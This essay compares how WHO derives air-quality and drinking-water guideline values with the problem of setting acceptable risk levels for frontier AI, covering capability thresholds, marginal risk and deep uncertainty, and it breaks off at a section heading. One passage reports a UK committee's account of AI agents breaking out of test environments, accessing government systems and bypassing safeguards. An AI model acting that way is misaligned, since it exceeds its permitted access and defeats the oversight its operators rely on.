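# Setting acceptable risk levels for frontier AI with the guideline values and interim targets of public health

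## Guideline values, interim targets and the question of acceptable AI risk

A guideline value is a numerical exposure level that a health body recommends, for example for fine particles in the air or a chemical in drinking water. The World Health Organization (WHO) has issued guideline values for air since 1987. They are not legally binding, and governments decide how to use them. For places where the air is too polluted to realistically reach the guideline value soon, WHO also publishes interim targets, which are less strict levels meant as steps towards it. The current guidelines (WHO, 2021) set the guideline value for fine particles at a yearly average of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, with interim targets of 35, 25, 15 and 10.

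Governments and companies that deal with frontier AI models have no risk limits as settled as those in public health. They need to decide how much danger from a model is too much before the evidence is complete. Health bodies have worked that way for decades. The studies behind a pollution limit never cover every population or every dose, but health bodies publish the limit with an account of how experts derived it, then correct it in a later edition.

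### Exposure and response

Exposure is contact with a harmful agent, measured as an amount over a period. Here the agent is PM2.5, particles no wider than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre. The 5 micrograms are an average over a year. For a single day, WHO recommends no more than 15, a level that a place may exceed on three or four days a year.

An exposure-response function is a curve showing the amount of harm at each level of exposure. Epidemiologists build it by comparing groups of people exposed to different levels of air pollution and calculating the relative risk, which is the risk in the more exposed group divided by the risk in the less exposed group.

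Suppose there are two towns of 100,000 people each, alike in age, income and smoking habits. Town A's air contains 5 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, and 1,000 of its residents die in a year from causes other than accidents. Town B's air contains 15 micrograms. The relative risk for a difference of 10 micrograms is 1.08, so we would expect 1,080 such deaths in Town B, 80 more than in Town A. WHO (2021) took this ratio from a review by Jie Chen and Gerard Hoek, who pooled 25 studies. The extra deaths show up only when the towns are compared, and no doctor could say which 80 people the pollution killed.

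Any such ratio is estimated from a sample of people, and another sample would have given a slightly different one. Statisticians therefore report a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 per cent of repeated studies. Here the interval runs from 1.06 to 1.09, which means between 1,060 and 1,090 expected deaths in Town B. If the interval had included 1, the data would have been compatible with no effect.

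A straight line through these figures gives 0.8 per cent more deaths for every extra microgram. At 35 micrograms, the least strict interim target, there would be 1,240 deaths for every 1,000 in Town A. WHO calculates this the same way but warns that the line may bend at higher concentrations. Working out the number of extra deaths also requires knowing how many people would die anyway. A relative risk of 1.08 means 80 extra deaths if that number is 1,000, but less than one a year for a disease that kills ten people a year in Town A.

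### Advice, law and tolerance

A figure such as 5 micrograms can be advice, a legal limit or a statement of how much harm a society will tolerate, and people who argue about limits often switch between these meanings.

WHO's air quality guideline value is advisory and based only on health evidence. The experts who set it looked for the lowest concentration above which they were confident that deaths rise, and they counted any increase as relevant. They did not choose an acceptable number of deaths or identify a safe level. WHO says that effects are less certain below this concentration, and where no threshold exists, some harm remains even there.

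The term has a slightly different meaning in WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality*, where a guideline value is normally a concentration that poses no significant risk to health over a lifetime of drinking the water. For some chemicals, WHO sets a provisional value above the health-based one because treatment plants cannot reach the lower concentration or laboratories cannot measure it. Feasibility can therefore influence even WHO's advice, although WHO labels the values it affects. WHO also warns suppliers not to treat a guideline value as permission to let clean water deteriorate to that level.

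A legal standard is a limit that an authority can enforce. Its drafters have to decide things that a guideline value can leave open, such as how to measure, how to process the data and how many breaches to allow each year. They usually consider cost and technology as well as health, so WHO describes setting a standard as "a political decision".

National limits differ widely. The United States has adopted an annual PM2.5 limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, the European Union 10 and India 40, according to *China's 2026 revision of National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (Cai and Kan, 2026). China has chosen 25 for most of its territory, the same as WHO's second interim target, with a transitional limit of 30 until the end of 2030. *Time to harmonize national ambient air quality standards* (2017), a review of 170 countries, found great variation across the other common pollutants too. Since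 the health evidence is the same for every country, the review attributed the variation to technical feasibility, economic constraints, political pressure and social factors. WHO defends such differences in water standards and does not promote international ones, because it wants each country to weigh risks against benefits for itself.

A tolerable risk is a stated probability or burden of harm that a decision-maker will accept under given conditions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 for each year a plant operates is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Epidemiology cannot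 supply such figures, because setting them requires value judgements about how to weigh harm against benefit, how to treat uncertainty about both, and how much to spend on safety.

On a straight-line estimate, people who breathe air at the American limit of 9 micrograms have a death rate about 3 per cent higher than people at WHO's level of 5. At the Indian limit of 40, the difference is 28 per cent, if the line holds that far. A government that adopts such a limit has in effect accepted the extra deaths, even if it never states the number. It could also start by declaring the increase it would tolerate and derive the limit from that. Tolerating 2 per cent more deaths than at WHO's level would give a limit of 7.5 micrograms.

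WHO derives its air quality guideline values from evidence of harm, while nuclear and aviation regulators start with a tolerable probability and work back to what the plant or aircraft must achieve. An AI limit could in principle be set either way. The two approaches would require different evidence and make different people accountable for the result.

### The terms of AI risk

Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Which models qualify changes as AI advances, so a rule written for frontier models one year applies to different models the next.

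In this field, as in most safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a risk threshold sets a limit on that combination. Koessler and colleagues offer a template that limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice obtain a biological weapon, beyond which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Developers rely mostly on capability thresholds because testing what a model can do is far easier than estimating the harm that will follow.

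A model's capability is like the concentration of a pollutant, which can be measured, and risk is like the deaths that result, which are what we care about. The analogy is loose because the residents of Town B can't avoid breathing the dust, whereas a dangerous capability leads to harm only if a person misuses it or the model itself acts on it, and defences then fail. Koessler and colleagues add that risk depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Air quality experts use an exposure-response function to estimate harm from a measured concentration, but AI developers have no accepted equivalent for capability.

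Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, whereas inherent risk is the risk of the model without them. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The paper warns that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten successive releases adds 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total rises by 63 per cent. Town B would have the same problem if it compared its air each year only with the previous year's and never with the guideline value of 5 micrograms.

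### Statistical and deep uncertainty

The interval from 1.06 to 1.09 reflects ordinary statistical uncertainty. The researchers broadly agree on what to measure and the form of the model, they have many deaths to count, and more data of the same kind would narrow the range.

Deep uncertainty is a different condition. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as one in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe how a system works, the probabilities to attach to its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The term goes back to work that Robert Lempert and colleagues published in 2003. An encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel distinguishes deep uncertainty from uncertainty that analysts can treat with probabilities. They cannot treat doubt about the structure of the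 model itself or disagreement among experts over the odds this way, and the entry describes this kind of uncertainty as more important and harder to handle.

*Defining uncertainty* (2003), by Warren Walker and colleagues, laid part of the groundwork with a typology of uncertainty. It argued that the disciplines advising on policy had no shared vocabulary for what they did not know and no shared way to classify it. Analysts now commonly use a scale that runs from complete certainty to total ignorance. Near the certain end, they can attach a probability to each future. Further along, they can list plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. Close to total ignorance, they are aware only that they don't know what could happen.

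Frontier AI fits every part of RAND's definition. There is no agreed causal model linking a score on a test of biological knowledge to an outbreak. Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk highly unreliable in 2024, and two years later Ziosi and colleagues found that the field still had no stable scientific consensus. People also disagree about value, such as how much extra risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. Under these conditions a confidence interval can mislead, because an analyst could calculate a narrow one from a model that omits the way the harm actually occurs.

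Air pollution also has this problem, because nobody can be confident about the shape of the exposure-response curve below the lowest well-studied concentrations. WHO sets the guideline value roughly where the data become sparse and does not guess at the effects of lower concentrations. This works because there is a large body of evidence on concentrations above that value, but no comparable evidence exists for the gravest AI harms.

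Decision analysts have techniques for deep uncertainty. One, Robust Decision Making, is common in climate and disaster planning. The analyst tests each option against many plausible futures and looks for options that perform acceptably in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues judge that the suitability of such techniques for frontier AI is largely untested.

### Why the question is live

At an international summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks from their models intolerable. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered it an open problem to define acceptable risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harm.

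*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The report followed incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

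The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also holds that the Government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept. WHO takes a similar view of drinking water. It says that society as a whole has a role in deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and it leaves each country to make the final decision on whether the benefits justify the costs. The committee, however, has no equivalent of WHO's guideline values to start from.

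A government can defend a risk level if a sceptic can trace it to evidence and an openly stated value judgement, and can revise it if there is a known procedure for changing it in response to new evidence. WHO revised its guideline value for PM2.5 in this way. The 2005 edition set the value at 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Studies in places with cleaner air then found harm at lower concentrations, so in 2021 WHO halved the guideline value and kept 10 as the last interim target. Would the same method produce risk levels for frontier AI that people can defend and revise?

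## How WHO derives an air quality guideline

WHO set its annual guideline value for PM2.5, 5 micrograms per cubic metre, by averaging five numbers, each from a study of people who breathed fairly clean air. It has published the procedure's eight steps and its reasons for each, so readers can repeat the calculation and see where the experts had to use judgement.

The experts first decided to ask, for each pollutant, how much the risk of a health outcome rises with each unit of exposure and what the lowest concentration is at which anyone has measured a rise. They then commissioned systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. For the annual guideline values they counted only deaths, so illnesses that disable people without killing them did not affect the guideline of 5 µg/m³ for fine particles (PM2.5).

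### The eight steps

Step 1 is to estimate the relative risk. For PM2.5 this is Chen and Hoek's 1.08 for every 10 micrograms, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.09. Their pooling method gives more weight to the more precise studies and allows the true effect to differ from place to place. WHO normally uses such an estimate only if the interval excludes 1 and the certainty of the evidence is at least moderate. The PM2.5 estimate easily met both conditions. WHO applies the first condition flexibly because air pollution has no known health benefits, so a borderline result is more likely to reflect real harm than chance. For example, it set a value for ozone even though the interval began at exactly 1.00.

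Step 2 is to find the lowest exposure that the studies cover well. Suppose we rank everyone in a study by the air they breathe. The 5th percentile is the concentration below which the 5 per cent with the cleanest air live. So few people live below that point that the shape of the exposure-response curve there is very uncertain. WHO could obtain or calculate a 5th percentile for 18 of the 25 studies that Chen and Hoek had pooled. The five lowest were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 micrograms, and their mean is:

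(3.0 + 3.2 + 3.5 + 4.8 + 6.7) ÷ 5 = 4.2

Two of these studies are awkward to rely on. The one with a 5th percentile of 6.7 found no effect of PM2.5 on deaths, and the one with 4.8 found no effect below 8 micrograms. WHO therefore repeated the calculation with the next two studies in line, whose 5th percentiles were 7.1 and 7.8:

(3.0 + 3.2 + 3.5 + 7.1 + 7.8) ÷ 5 = 4.9

In step 3, the experts decide how large an increase in deaths is worth preventing. For long-term exposure, they chose any increase at all, which they considered closest to the ideal of a limit based on health alone. Because they accepted no increase in deaths above the lowest well-studied exposure, that exposure became the starting point for the guideline value in step 4. It lay between 4.2 and 4.9, and WHO concluded that the data supported a value of no more than 5.

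Step 5 repeats the derivation for specific causes of death and adopts the lowest result, so that a limit based on all deaths does not allow a large number of deaths from one disease. The relative risks were somewhat higher than for all deaths: 1.11 for circulatory disease, 1.10 for respiratory disease and 1.12 for lung cancer. The starting points ranged from 4.0 to 6.2, depending on the disease and the studies chosen, and WHO kept the value at 5.

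The last three steps are checks. In step 6 the experts look for serious flaws in the studies with the lowest exposures. They found none that would disqualify any of the five. In step 7 they consider research published after the systematic review closed. Adding it left the relative risk at 1.08. In step 8 they ask whether the pollutant causes the deaths, because a precise association could still arise if, say, people in more polluted towns also smoked more. They relied on assessments by bodies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and Health Canada, which had judged the links between particles and death to be causal or likely causal.

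WHO uses the relative risk of 1.08 only to decide whether to calculate a guideline value, and does not use it in the calculation that produces 5. If the relative risk had been 1.03 or 1.30, with equally good evidence from the same studies, the guideline value would have been the same. The method requires good evidence that harm occurs and a record of the exposures at which researchers have looked for it, but it works even with a poor estimate of the size of the harm. That is attractive for a field like frontier AI, where estimates of harm are poor, although the method also requires observations of many people at many levels of exposure.

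### The 24-hour value

Step 2 does not work for daily limits. Studies of daily pollution include some days with almost no particles in the air, so a limit derived from the cleanest days would be far lower than the annual value. Day-to-day changes in pollution also depend mostly on the weather, which governments cannot control.

WHO instead derives the 24-hour value from the annual value. Using daily PM2.5 measurements from 384 cities, it compared each city's 99th percentile, the level exceeded on only three or four days a year, with the city's long-term average. The ratio averaged 3.05. Multiplying the annual value of 5 by 3 gives the 24-hour value of 15. The 2005 edition had assumed a ratio of 2.5 without supporting data, which gave a 24-hour value of 25 from an annual value of 10.

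At this step, WHO no longer applies the rule that any increase in deaths matters. It calculates from studies of daily deaths that mortality is 0.65 per cent higher on a day at 15 micrograms than on a day at 5. It accepts this increase because such days are rare wherever the air meets the annual value. Town A has 1,000 deaths a year, or fewer than three on an average day, so four days a year at 15 micrograms would add less than one death in a decade.

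### Grading the evidence

WHO guidelines on all subjects use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Its designers had clinical medicine in mind. Evidence from randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because people who received a treatment may already have differed from those who did not.

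Almost all the human evidence on air pollution is observational, so under the clinical rule its certainty would have started at low. A WHO working group adapted the scheme to start at moderate instead. The group did not choose high, because an unmeasured factor could always explain part of an observed association. Graders then consider five domains that can each lower the certainty by one or two levels, and three that can each raise it by one.

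WHO commissioned Orellano, Kasdagli and colleagues to update Chen and Hoek's review. Their 2024 paper, *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, gives a full set of judgements for PM2.5 and deaths from all causes.

| Domain | Question for the graders | Judgement by Orellano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Can lower the certainty* | | |
| Limitations in the studies | Do flawed studies drive the result? | No change |
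| Indirectness | Did the studies address a different question? | No change |
| Inconsistency | Do the results conflict? | No change, despite wide variation |
| Imprecision | Are there too few data? | No change |
| Publication bias | Are studies that found no effect missing from the literature? | No change |
| *Can raise the certainty* | | |
| Large effect | Is the effect too large for a hidden factor to explain? | No change |
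| Confounding towards no effect | Would all plausible hidden factors have masked the harm? | No change |
| Exposure-response gradient | Does harm rise with exposure? | Up one level |

The evidence therefore moved from moderate to high, the same grade as in 2021. The judgement on inconsistency is the most debatable. The updated relative risk, averaged across all the places studied, was 1.095, with a confidence interval from 1.064 to 1.127. Graders also calculate an 80 per cent prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the effect in a new place would fall four times out of five. It ran from 0.966 to 1.241. Under the review's own rule, a prediction interval that includes 1 and is more than twice as wide as the confidence interval may indicate a problem. This one included 1 and was more than four times as wide, but Orellano and colleagues kept the grade because the individual studies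 consistently pointed towards harm.

The 2021 guidelines were stricter about ozone and respiratory deaths. WHO graded the certainty there as low, citing a prediction interval exactly twice as wide as the confidence interval. Graders who follow the same scheme can evidently reach different conclusions. For PM2.5 the choice made no practical difference, because a grade one level lower would still have been moderate, which is enough for a guideline value.

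The high certainty grade for PM2.5 applies to the whole body of evidence linking particles to death. Most of those studies took place where PM2.5 levels were well above the guideline value of 5 micrograms per cubic metre. WHO did not grade the few studies with the lowest exposures separately, because grades for a small number of studies are less robust. The link is less certain near the guideline value than the overall grade suggests.

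### When the evidence supports no number

In principle, WHO does not base a guideline value on evidence of low or very low certainty. As a precaution, its experts could make an exception and issue a conditional recommendation where exposure is widespread and the effect on public health is severe. They did not need this exception, because each of the six pollutants they set values for had evidence of at least moderate certainty for one or more health outcomes. For sulfur dioxide, the evidence on asthma was of low certainty, but the evidence on deaths was of high certainty.

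Black carbon (the main component of soot), ultrafine particles and desert dust did not qualify for guideline values. For these, WHO issued good practice statements, which recommend actions without setting a limit. WHO's rules allow such statements when experts are confident that an action would do far more good than harm and the evidence is so varied that formally reviewing it all would waste resources.

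The experts lacked the evidence to set a guideline value for any of the three types of particle, for different reasons. Studies have linked black carbon with heart disease and early death, in some cases at annual averages just above 1 microgram per cubic metre, but the experts considered the evidence for an effect separate from that of PM2.5 as a whole insufficient. Researchers had measured ultrafine particles, which are less than a tenth of a micrometre wide, over different size ranges and with different methods, so their results were hard to compare. Findings on desert dust varied between regions, and nobody had studied the effects of long-term exposure.

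WHO recommends that authorities measure black carbon, list its sources, reduce emissions and, where appropriate, develop their own standards. For dust storms, it recommends forecasts and warnings, monitoring, research into long-term effects, planting to hold the soil and, where there is enough water, cleaning the streets after a severe storm.

In its statement on ultrafine particles, WHO describes a daily average below 1,000 particles per cubic centimetre as low and one above 10,000 as high. The lower figure is typical of places without human emissions, and the higher one is typical of ordinary urban air. Neither figure is based on evidence of harm, so the lower one does not imply that 1,000 particles per cubic centimetre is safe. The figures help authorities decide which sources to tackle first.

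COMEAP (2022), the committee that advises the UK government on the medical effects of air pollutants, noted that the good practice statements are not based on the same kind of peer-reviewed systematic review as the guideline values. It suggested that toxicology, the study of how a substance damages the body, could guide further work where there are too few population studies. It also called for more monitoring of ultrafine particles in the UK, partly to make such studies possible.

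### A limit without an accepted risk

WHO states that its approach avoids deciding what exposure is safe and "avoids defining a so-called accepted level of risk". The evidence does not reveal a harmless concentration for any of the pollutants, so WHO has no basis for calling an exposure safe. Defining an accepted level of risk would mean declaring some number of deaths acceptable, which would conflict with clean air laws in some countries that do not accept harm to health from air pollution. WHO gives the example of the American Clean Air Act, which requires standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety".

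The procedure still involves value judgements. One is to count any increase in deaths as relevant, which WHO acknowledges its experts decided before looking at the results. But that judgement is about which harm to count, not the cost of preventing it.

The annual guideline values therefore imply different amounts of harm. To compare them, we can assume that each exposure-response line continues straight down to zero, as WHO did when it compared its own starting points. The relative risks and guideline values below are WHO's, and the last column is calculated from them.

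| Pollutant | Relative risk of death per 10 micrograms | Guideline value (micrograms per cubic metre) | Extra deaths at that value, compared with none of the pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 | 1.08 | 5 | 4% |
| PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) | 1.04 | 15 | 6% |
| Ozone (six-month peak season) | 1.01 | 60 | 6% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1.02 | 10 | 2% |

If the experts had started from a tolerable risk, they would have set each pollutant's concentration to give the same risk in the last column. At a risk of 2 per cent, the guideline value for PM2.5 would have been 2.5 µg/m³.

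For sulfur dioxide, WHO came close to doing this. It had no annual value from which to derive a daily one, so it looked at how much extra harm its daily values for other pollutants would allow. Ozone had the highest figures, with 1.72 per cent more deaths and 4.8 per cent more hospital visits for asthma on a day at the guideline value. WHO calculated that an extra 30 micrograms of sulfur dioxide would have a broadly similar effect, with 1.8 per cent more deaths and 3 per cent more asthma visits. It then added a background level of 10, which it calls "to some extent, arbitrary", to get a daily value of 40.

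COMEAP fairly describes the values for sulfur dioxide and carbon monoxide as posing a similar level of risk to the other daily values, so a level of risk helped to set these limits. The benchmark was 1.8 per cent, a figure that WHO's method had produced for other pollutants, though WHO never declared it acceptable. WHO can therefore say that it did not define an accepted risk for the annual values, but that is hard to maintain for these two daily ones.

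### How much the number depends on judgement

WHO calls its choice of studies pragmatic. It was reluctant to rely on the 5th percentile of a single study, but no rule sets the number of studies at five. The three lowest 5th percentiles for PM2.5 have a mean of 3.2 and the seven lowest have a mean of 5.2, so a different choice could have led to a guideline value of 3.

For ozone, WHO averaged three studies and obtained 60, or 64 without one that had a high risk of bias. Newer studies would have lowered the figure to 56, but WHO saw no reason to change the value. For nitrogen dioxide, it set aside the three lowest figures. One was an impossible −2.7, the result of estimating a percentile from a mean and a very large standard deviation. The next five averaged 8.8, and WHO set the guideline value at 10. These decisions are all defensible, and because WHO published them, critics can redo the calculations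 with other choices. For PM2.5, the alternatives are within a few micrograms of one another and far below the concentrations in heavily polluted cities.

The value depends more heavily on where researchers have worked. If every study had taken place in cities where even the cleanest districts had 20 micrograms of PM2.5, the same eight steps would have produced a guideline value of at least 20, although the particles would have been just as harmful. Something similar has happened with PM10, which includes all PM2.5 particles. The studies that measured PM10 had a mean 5th percentile of 15.1, so its guideline value is 15. But PM2.5 usually makes up 50 to 80 per cent of PM10 by weight, so air that just meets the PM10 value would typically contain 7.5 to 12 micrograms of PM2.5, well over the PM2.5 guideline value of 5. WHO knows about the mismatch and tells authorities that have both measurements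 to prefer the PM2.5 value.

WHO halved the PM2.5 value in 2021 for the same reason. It attributes the change mainly to newer studies of cleaner air, although its method had also become more formal.

Values can also rise. In 2021, WHO raised the daily value for sulfur dioxide from 20 to 40 because it considered the new figure better justified than the 2005 one, which had come from a precautionary judgement without a formal method. The value for nitrogen dioxide fell from 40 to 10, mainly because the experts based it on deaths in the general population instead of illness in children exposed to gas cooking.

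### Harm below the guideline value

The UK's expert committee, COMEAP, broadly accepted WHO's values and called them suitable as long-term targets for policy. It stressed that they are not thresholds below which pollution has no effect, and that reducing pollution further would probably still improve health. Some of COMEAP's members had taken part in WHO's work, so its opinion was not entirely independent.

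COMEAP also distinguished between populations and individuals. Each person may be able to tolerate a certain amount of pollution without harm, but that amount probably varies with age and health. A study of millions of people could therefore find harm at every concentration, even if many of them were unaffected.

Later research has strengthened the case that harm continues below 5 micrograms. *Particulate matter air pollution*, a review from September 2025, describes three large studies of low-pollution areas in the United States, Canada and Europe. All three linked pollution to deaths down to the lowest concentration observed, about 4 micrograms. *Burden of disease attributable to PM2.5 at low exposure levels*, from December 2025, cites research that found higher mortality at concentrations as low as 2.5 micrograms. According to *Breathing in harm*, a review from September 2026, a study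 of more than 7.1 million Canadians also found a significant risk below 5 micrograms.

The size of the effect at these levels is much less certain. Resua Rojas, Vachon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term exposure to ambient PM2.5 and mortality*, followed 7.5 million adults in Quebec, almost a million of whom died between 2002 and 2017. They analysed the data in two ways. The standard analysis compared people who died with others of the same age who were still alive. The second compared each dead person's exposure in the year of death with their exposure in earlier years, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as sex or smoking history.

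Both analyses found more deaths at higher concentrations, but their estimates for the cleanest air differed widely. Between 3.8 and 6.5 micrograms, the risk of death rose by 1 per cent in the standard analysis and by 40 per cent in the second. The larger figure is hard to believe because the pooled estimate is only 8 per cent for an increase of 10 micrograms. One possible explanation is that the year of death is always the last year of a person's record, when they were oldest and the air was generally cleaner, so the result depends heavily on how well the statistical model adjusts for age and calendar year. The smaller figure is also uncertain because the researchers had no data on individual smoking or diet.

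Wendt Hess and Chan (2025), in *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, used records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and analysed the lowest tenth of exposures separately. In that group, exposed to 4.68 micrograms or less, the odds of death rose by 1.3 per cent for each extra microgram. When they divided people by race, they found the increase only among Native Americans, who accounted for about 3 per cent of the deaths. The association was no longer statistically significant when Native Americans were excluded.

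Native Americans may be more vulnerable because of poverty, chronic illness and poor access to health care. But Wendt Hess and Chan say that other local hazards might also explain the result, or that the models might underestimate pollution in the mountainous western regions where most of these people lived. They also had no data on whether individuals smoked. Exposures within the lowest tenth vary so little that a small effect would be hard to detect, so the finding does not show that everyone else is safe below 5 micrograms. But it suggests that a population average can conceal a much larger risk to a small group within it.

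Such evidence could lower the guideline value again. The 5th percentile in the Quebec study was 3.8. If that figure replaced the 6.7 in WHO's list, the mean would fall from 4.2 to 3.7, and the guideline value could become 4. The experts would first have to check whether the Quebec study overlaps with others on the list, because at least one of them already draws on a Canadian census cohort. Under step 3 any increase in deaths counts, so the experts would not have to decide whether a 1 per cent rise between 3.8 and 6.5 micrograms is large enough to matter.

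## How health agencies set limits when human evidence is thin

WHO can base its air quality values on human studies because researchers have recorded deaths among millions of people who breathed polluted air. No such record exists for most chemicals in drinking water. Researchers may not give volunteers a suspected poison, and when a town has drunk contaminated water, they seldom know how much of the chemical each resident swallowed. WHO prefers human studies when they are available, but it usually has to rely on animal experiments.

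These experiments use small numbers of animals and high doses, whereas a water limit has to protect whole populations from low doses over a lifetime. Toxicologists believe that most poisons have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. For those, WHO takes a dose that did not visibly harm the animals and divides it by a safety margin. WHO assumes that chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA have no threshold, since in theory any dose could cause the mutation that starts a tumour. No margin would make such a chemical harmless, so WHO states how much risk it will tolerate and calculates the concentration that corresponds to that risk.

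### Dividing the harmless dose

Antimony is a metal that dissolves into tap water from pipes and fittings. WHO derived its limit from an experiment in which rats drank an antimony salt for 90 days. Rats on high doses ate and drank less and gained less weight. The highest dose without these effects, which toxicologists call the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), was 6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

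WHO divides the NOAEL by uncertainty factors, which allow for gaps in the evidence. The result is the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can swallow every day for life without appreciable risk to health:

tolerable daily intake = NOAEL ÷ uncertainty factors

For antimony, the intake per kilogram of body weight is:

6 milligrams ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.006 milligrams, or 6 micrograms

One factor of 10 covers the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats. Another covers differences between people, because a limit that protects the average adult may not protect someone who is old or ill. WHO normally applies both, for a combined factor of 100. For antimony, it added a further factor of 10 because 90 days is a short time for judging the effects of drinking the water for a lifetime. It may also add a factor when the experimenters never found a harmless dose, or when the harm is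 especially severe, such as fetal malformation.

The reasons for these factors are sound, but their size is a default. When toxicologists have measured how quickly rats and people absorb and break down a chemical, and how strongly their tissues react to it, WHO replaces the default with a factor calculated from those measurements. It also uses a factor below 10 when people are known to be less sensitive than the test animal.

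A NOAEL can only be one of the doses that the experimenters chose to test, and a small experiment can easily miss harm. If a dose harms 5 per cent of animals, there is a 60 per cent chance that a group of ten will include no affected animal, compared with 8 per cent for a group of fifty. A smaller experiment can therefore produce a higher NOAEL and a laxer limit.

The benchmark dose corrects this. Analysts fit a curve to the results at all the doses and find the dose at which harm rises by a small amount chosen in advance, such as 5 or 10 per cent. They use the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose as the starting point for the limit. Small experiments give wider intervals and lower starting points, so poor data make the limit stricter. WHO increasingly prefers this starting point where the data allow it, and divides it by uncertainty factors in the same way.

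### From a daily intake to a water limit

People drink different amounts and also take in chemicals from food and air. WHO converts the tolerable intake into a concentration in water as follows:

guideline value = (tolerable daily intake × body weight × share allotted to water) ÷ litres drunk a day

It assumes an adult of 60 kilograms who drinks 2 litres a day. For antimony it allotted 10 per cent of the tolerable intake to water:

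(6 × 60 × 0.10) ÷ 2 = 18 micrograms per litre

WHO rounds most values to one significant figure to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence has, and the guideline value is 20.

A bottle-fed infant drinks far more for its size than an adult. WHO assumes an infant weighs 5 kilograms and drinks 0.75 litres a day, which would make the limit for antimony 4 micrograms per litre. WHO uses these infant figures only for chemicals to which infants are particularly vulnerable, and relies on the uncertainty factors to protect infants from the rest.

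The share allotted to water depends on how much of the chemical people get from other sources. WHO caps the share at 80 per cent to leave room for those sources, and uses 20 per cent where it lacks good data. The default used to be 10 per cent, which WHO came to regard as excessively conservative. WHO updates old values only when it reassesses the chemical, so the antimony value, which dates from 2003, still uses 10 per cent. Changing the share to 20 per cent would raise the antimony limit to 40 micrograms per litre without any new evidence about antimony.

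The calculation is the same for other chemicals, but the judgements that go into it vary a good deal. The figures below are WHO's.

| Substance | Starting dose (milligrams per kilogram a day) | Total uncertainty factor | Share allotted to water | Resulting level (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony | 6 | 1,000 | 10% | 20 |
| Aldrin and dieldrin (pesticides) | 0.025 | 250 | 1% | 0.03 |
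| Aluminium | 50 | 300 | 20% | 900 |
| Anatoxin-a (a toxin from cyanobacteria) | 0.098 | 100 | 100% | 30 |

The drinking-water limit for aldrin and dieldrin depends more on the 1 per cent share of the tolerable daily intake allocated to water than on the toxicology. WHO chose that share when people took in far more of these pesticides from food, and now calls it "probably very conservative". With a 20 per cent share, the limit would be twenty times higher.

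Aluminium had no established harmless dose, so the experts started from the lowest dose that had an effect. They also lacked long-term studies of the most relevant kinds of harm. Both gaps were reasons for a larger factor, but the experts decided an extra factor of 3 was enough because the body probably absorbs less of the aluminium in food than of the compounds in the experiments. WHO did not adopt the resulting 900 micrograms as a guideline value, because well-run treatment plants already keep aluminium to 200 or less.

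### When the margin is too wide

WHO labels a guideline value provisional when the total uncertainty factor is 1,000 or more. It warns that such a value may be far below the concentration that would harm people, and that new data are more likely to change it. Antimony's uncertainty factor is exactly 1,000, but WHO lists its value without the label.

WHO declined to set a guideline value for anatoxins. These toxins come from cyanobacteria that bloom in lakes, and they have killed dogs soon after being swallowed. No repeated-dose study had found a dose that seriously harmed animals without killing them. In the main experiment, which lasted 28 days, no dose had effects clearly due to the toxin, but one mouse died without explanation at each of two doses. WHO used the next lower dose as its starting point.

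The total uncertainty factor was only 100, so its size was not the obstacle to setting a guideline value. WHO could have multiplied it by another 10 to get a lower number, but that number would have had no better evidence behind it. WHO published 30 micrograms per litre as a "provisional reference value" for authorities that find the toxin in their water and need a figure to act on. It says such values are too uncertain for regulations or standards.

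When studies of a chemical are missing, agencies normally add an uncertainty factor, which lowers the limit. WHO's drinking water limit for antimony, for example, includes a factor because the study behind it was short. If a lifetime study found the same dose harmless, WHO could drop that factor and raise the limit from 20 to 200 micrograms per litre. Anyone who wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to pay for the missing study. WHO's limit for fine particles is an exception, because it would have been higher without studies of people breathing clean air.

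### Working back from a tolerable risk

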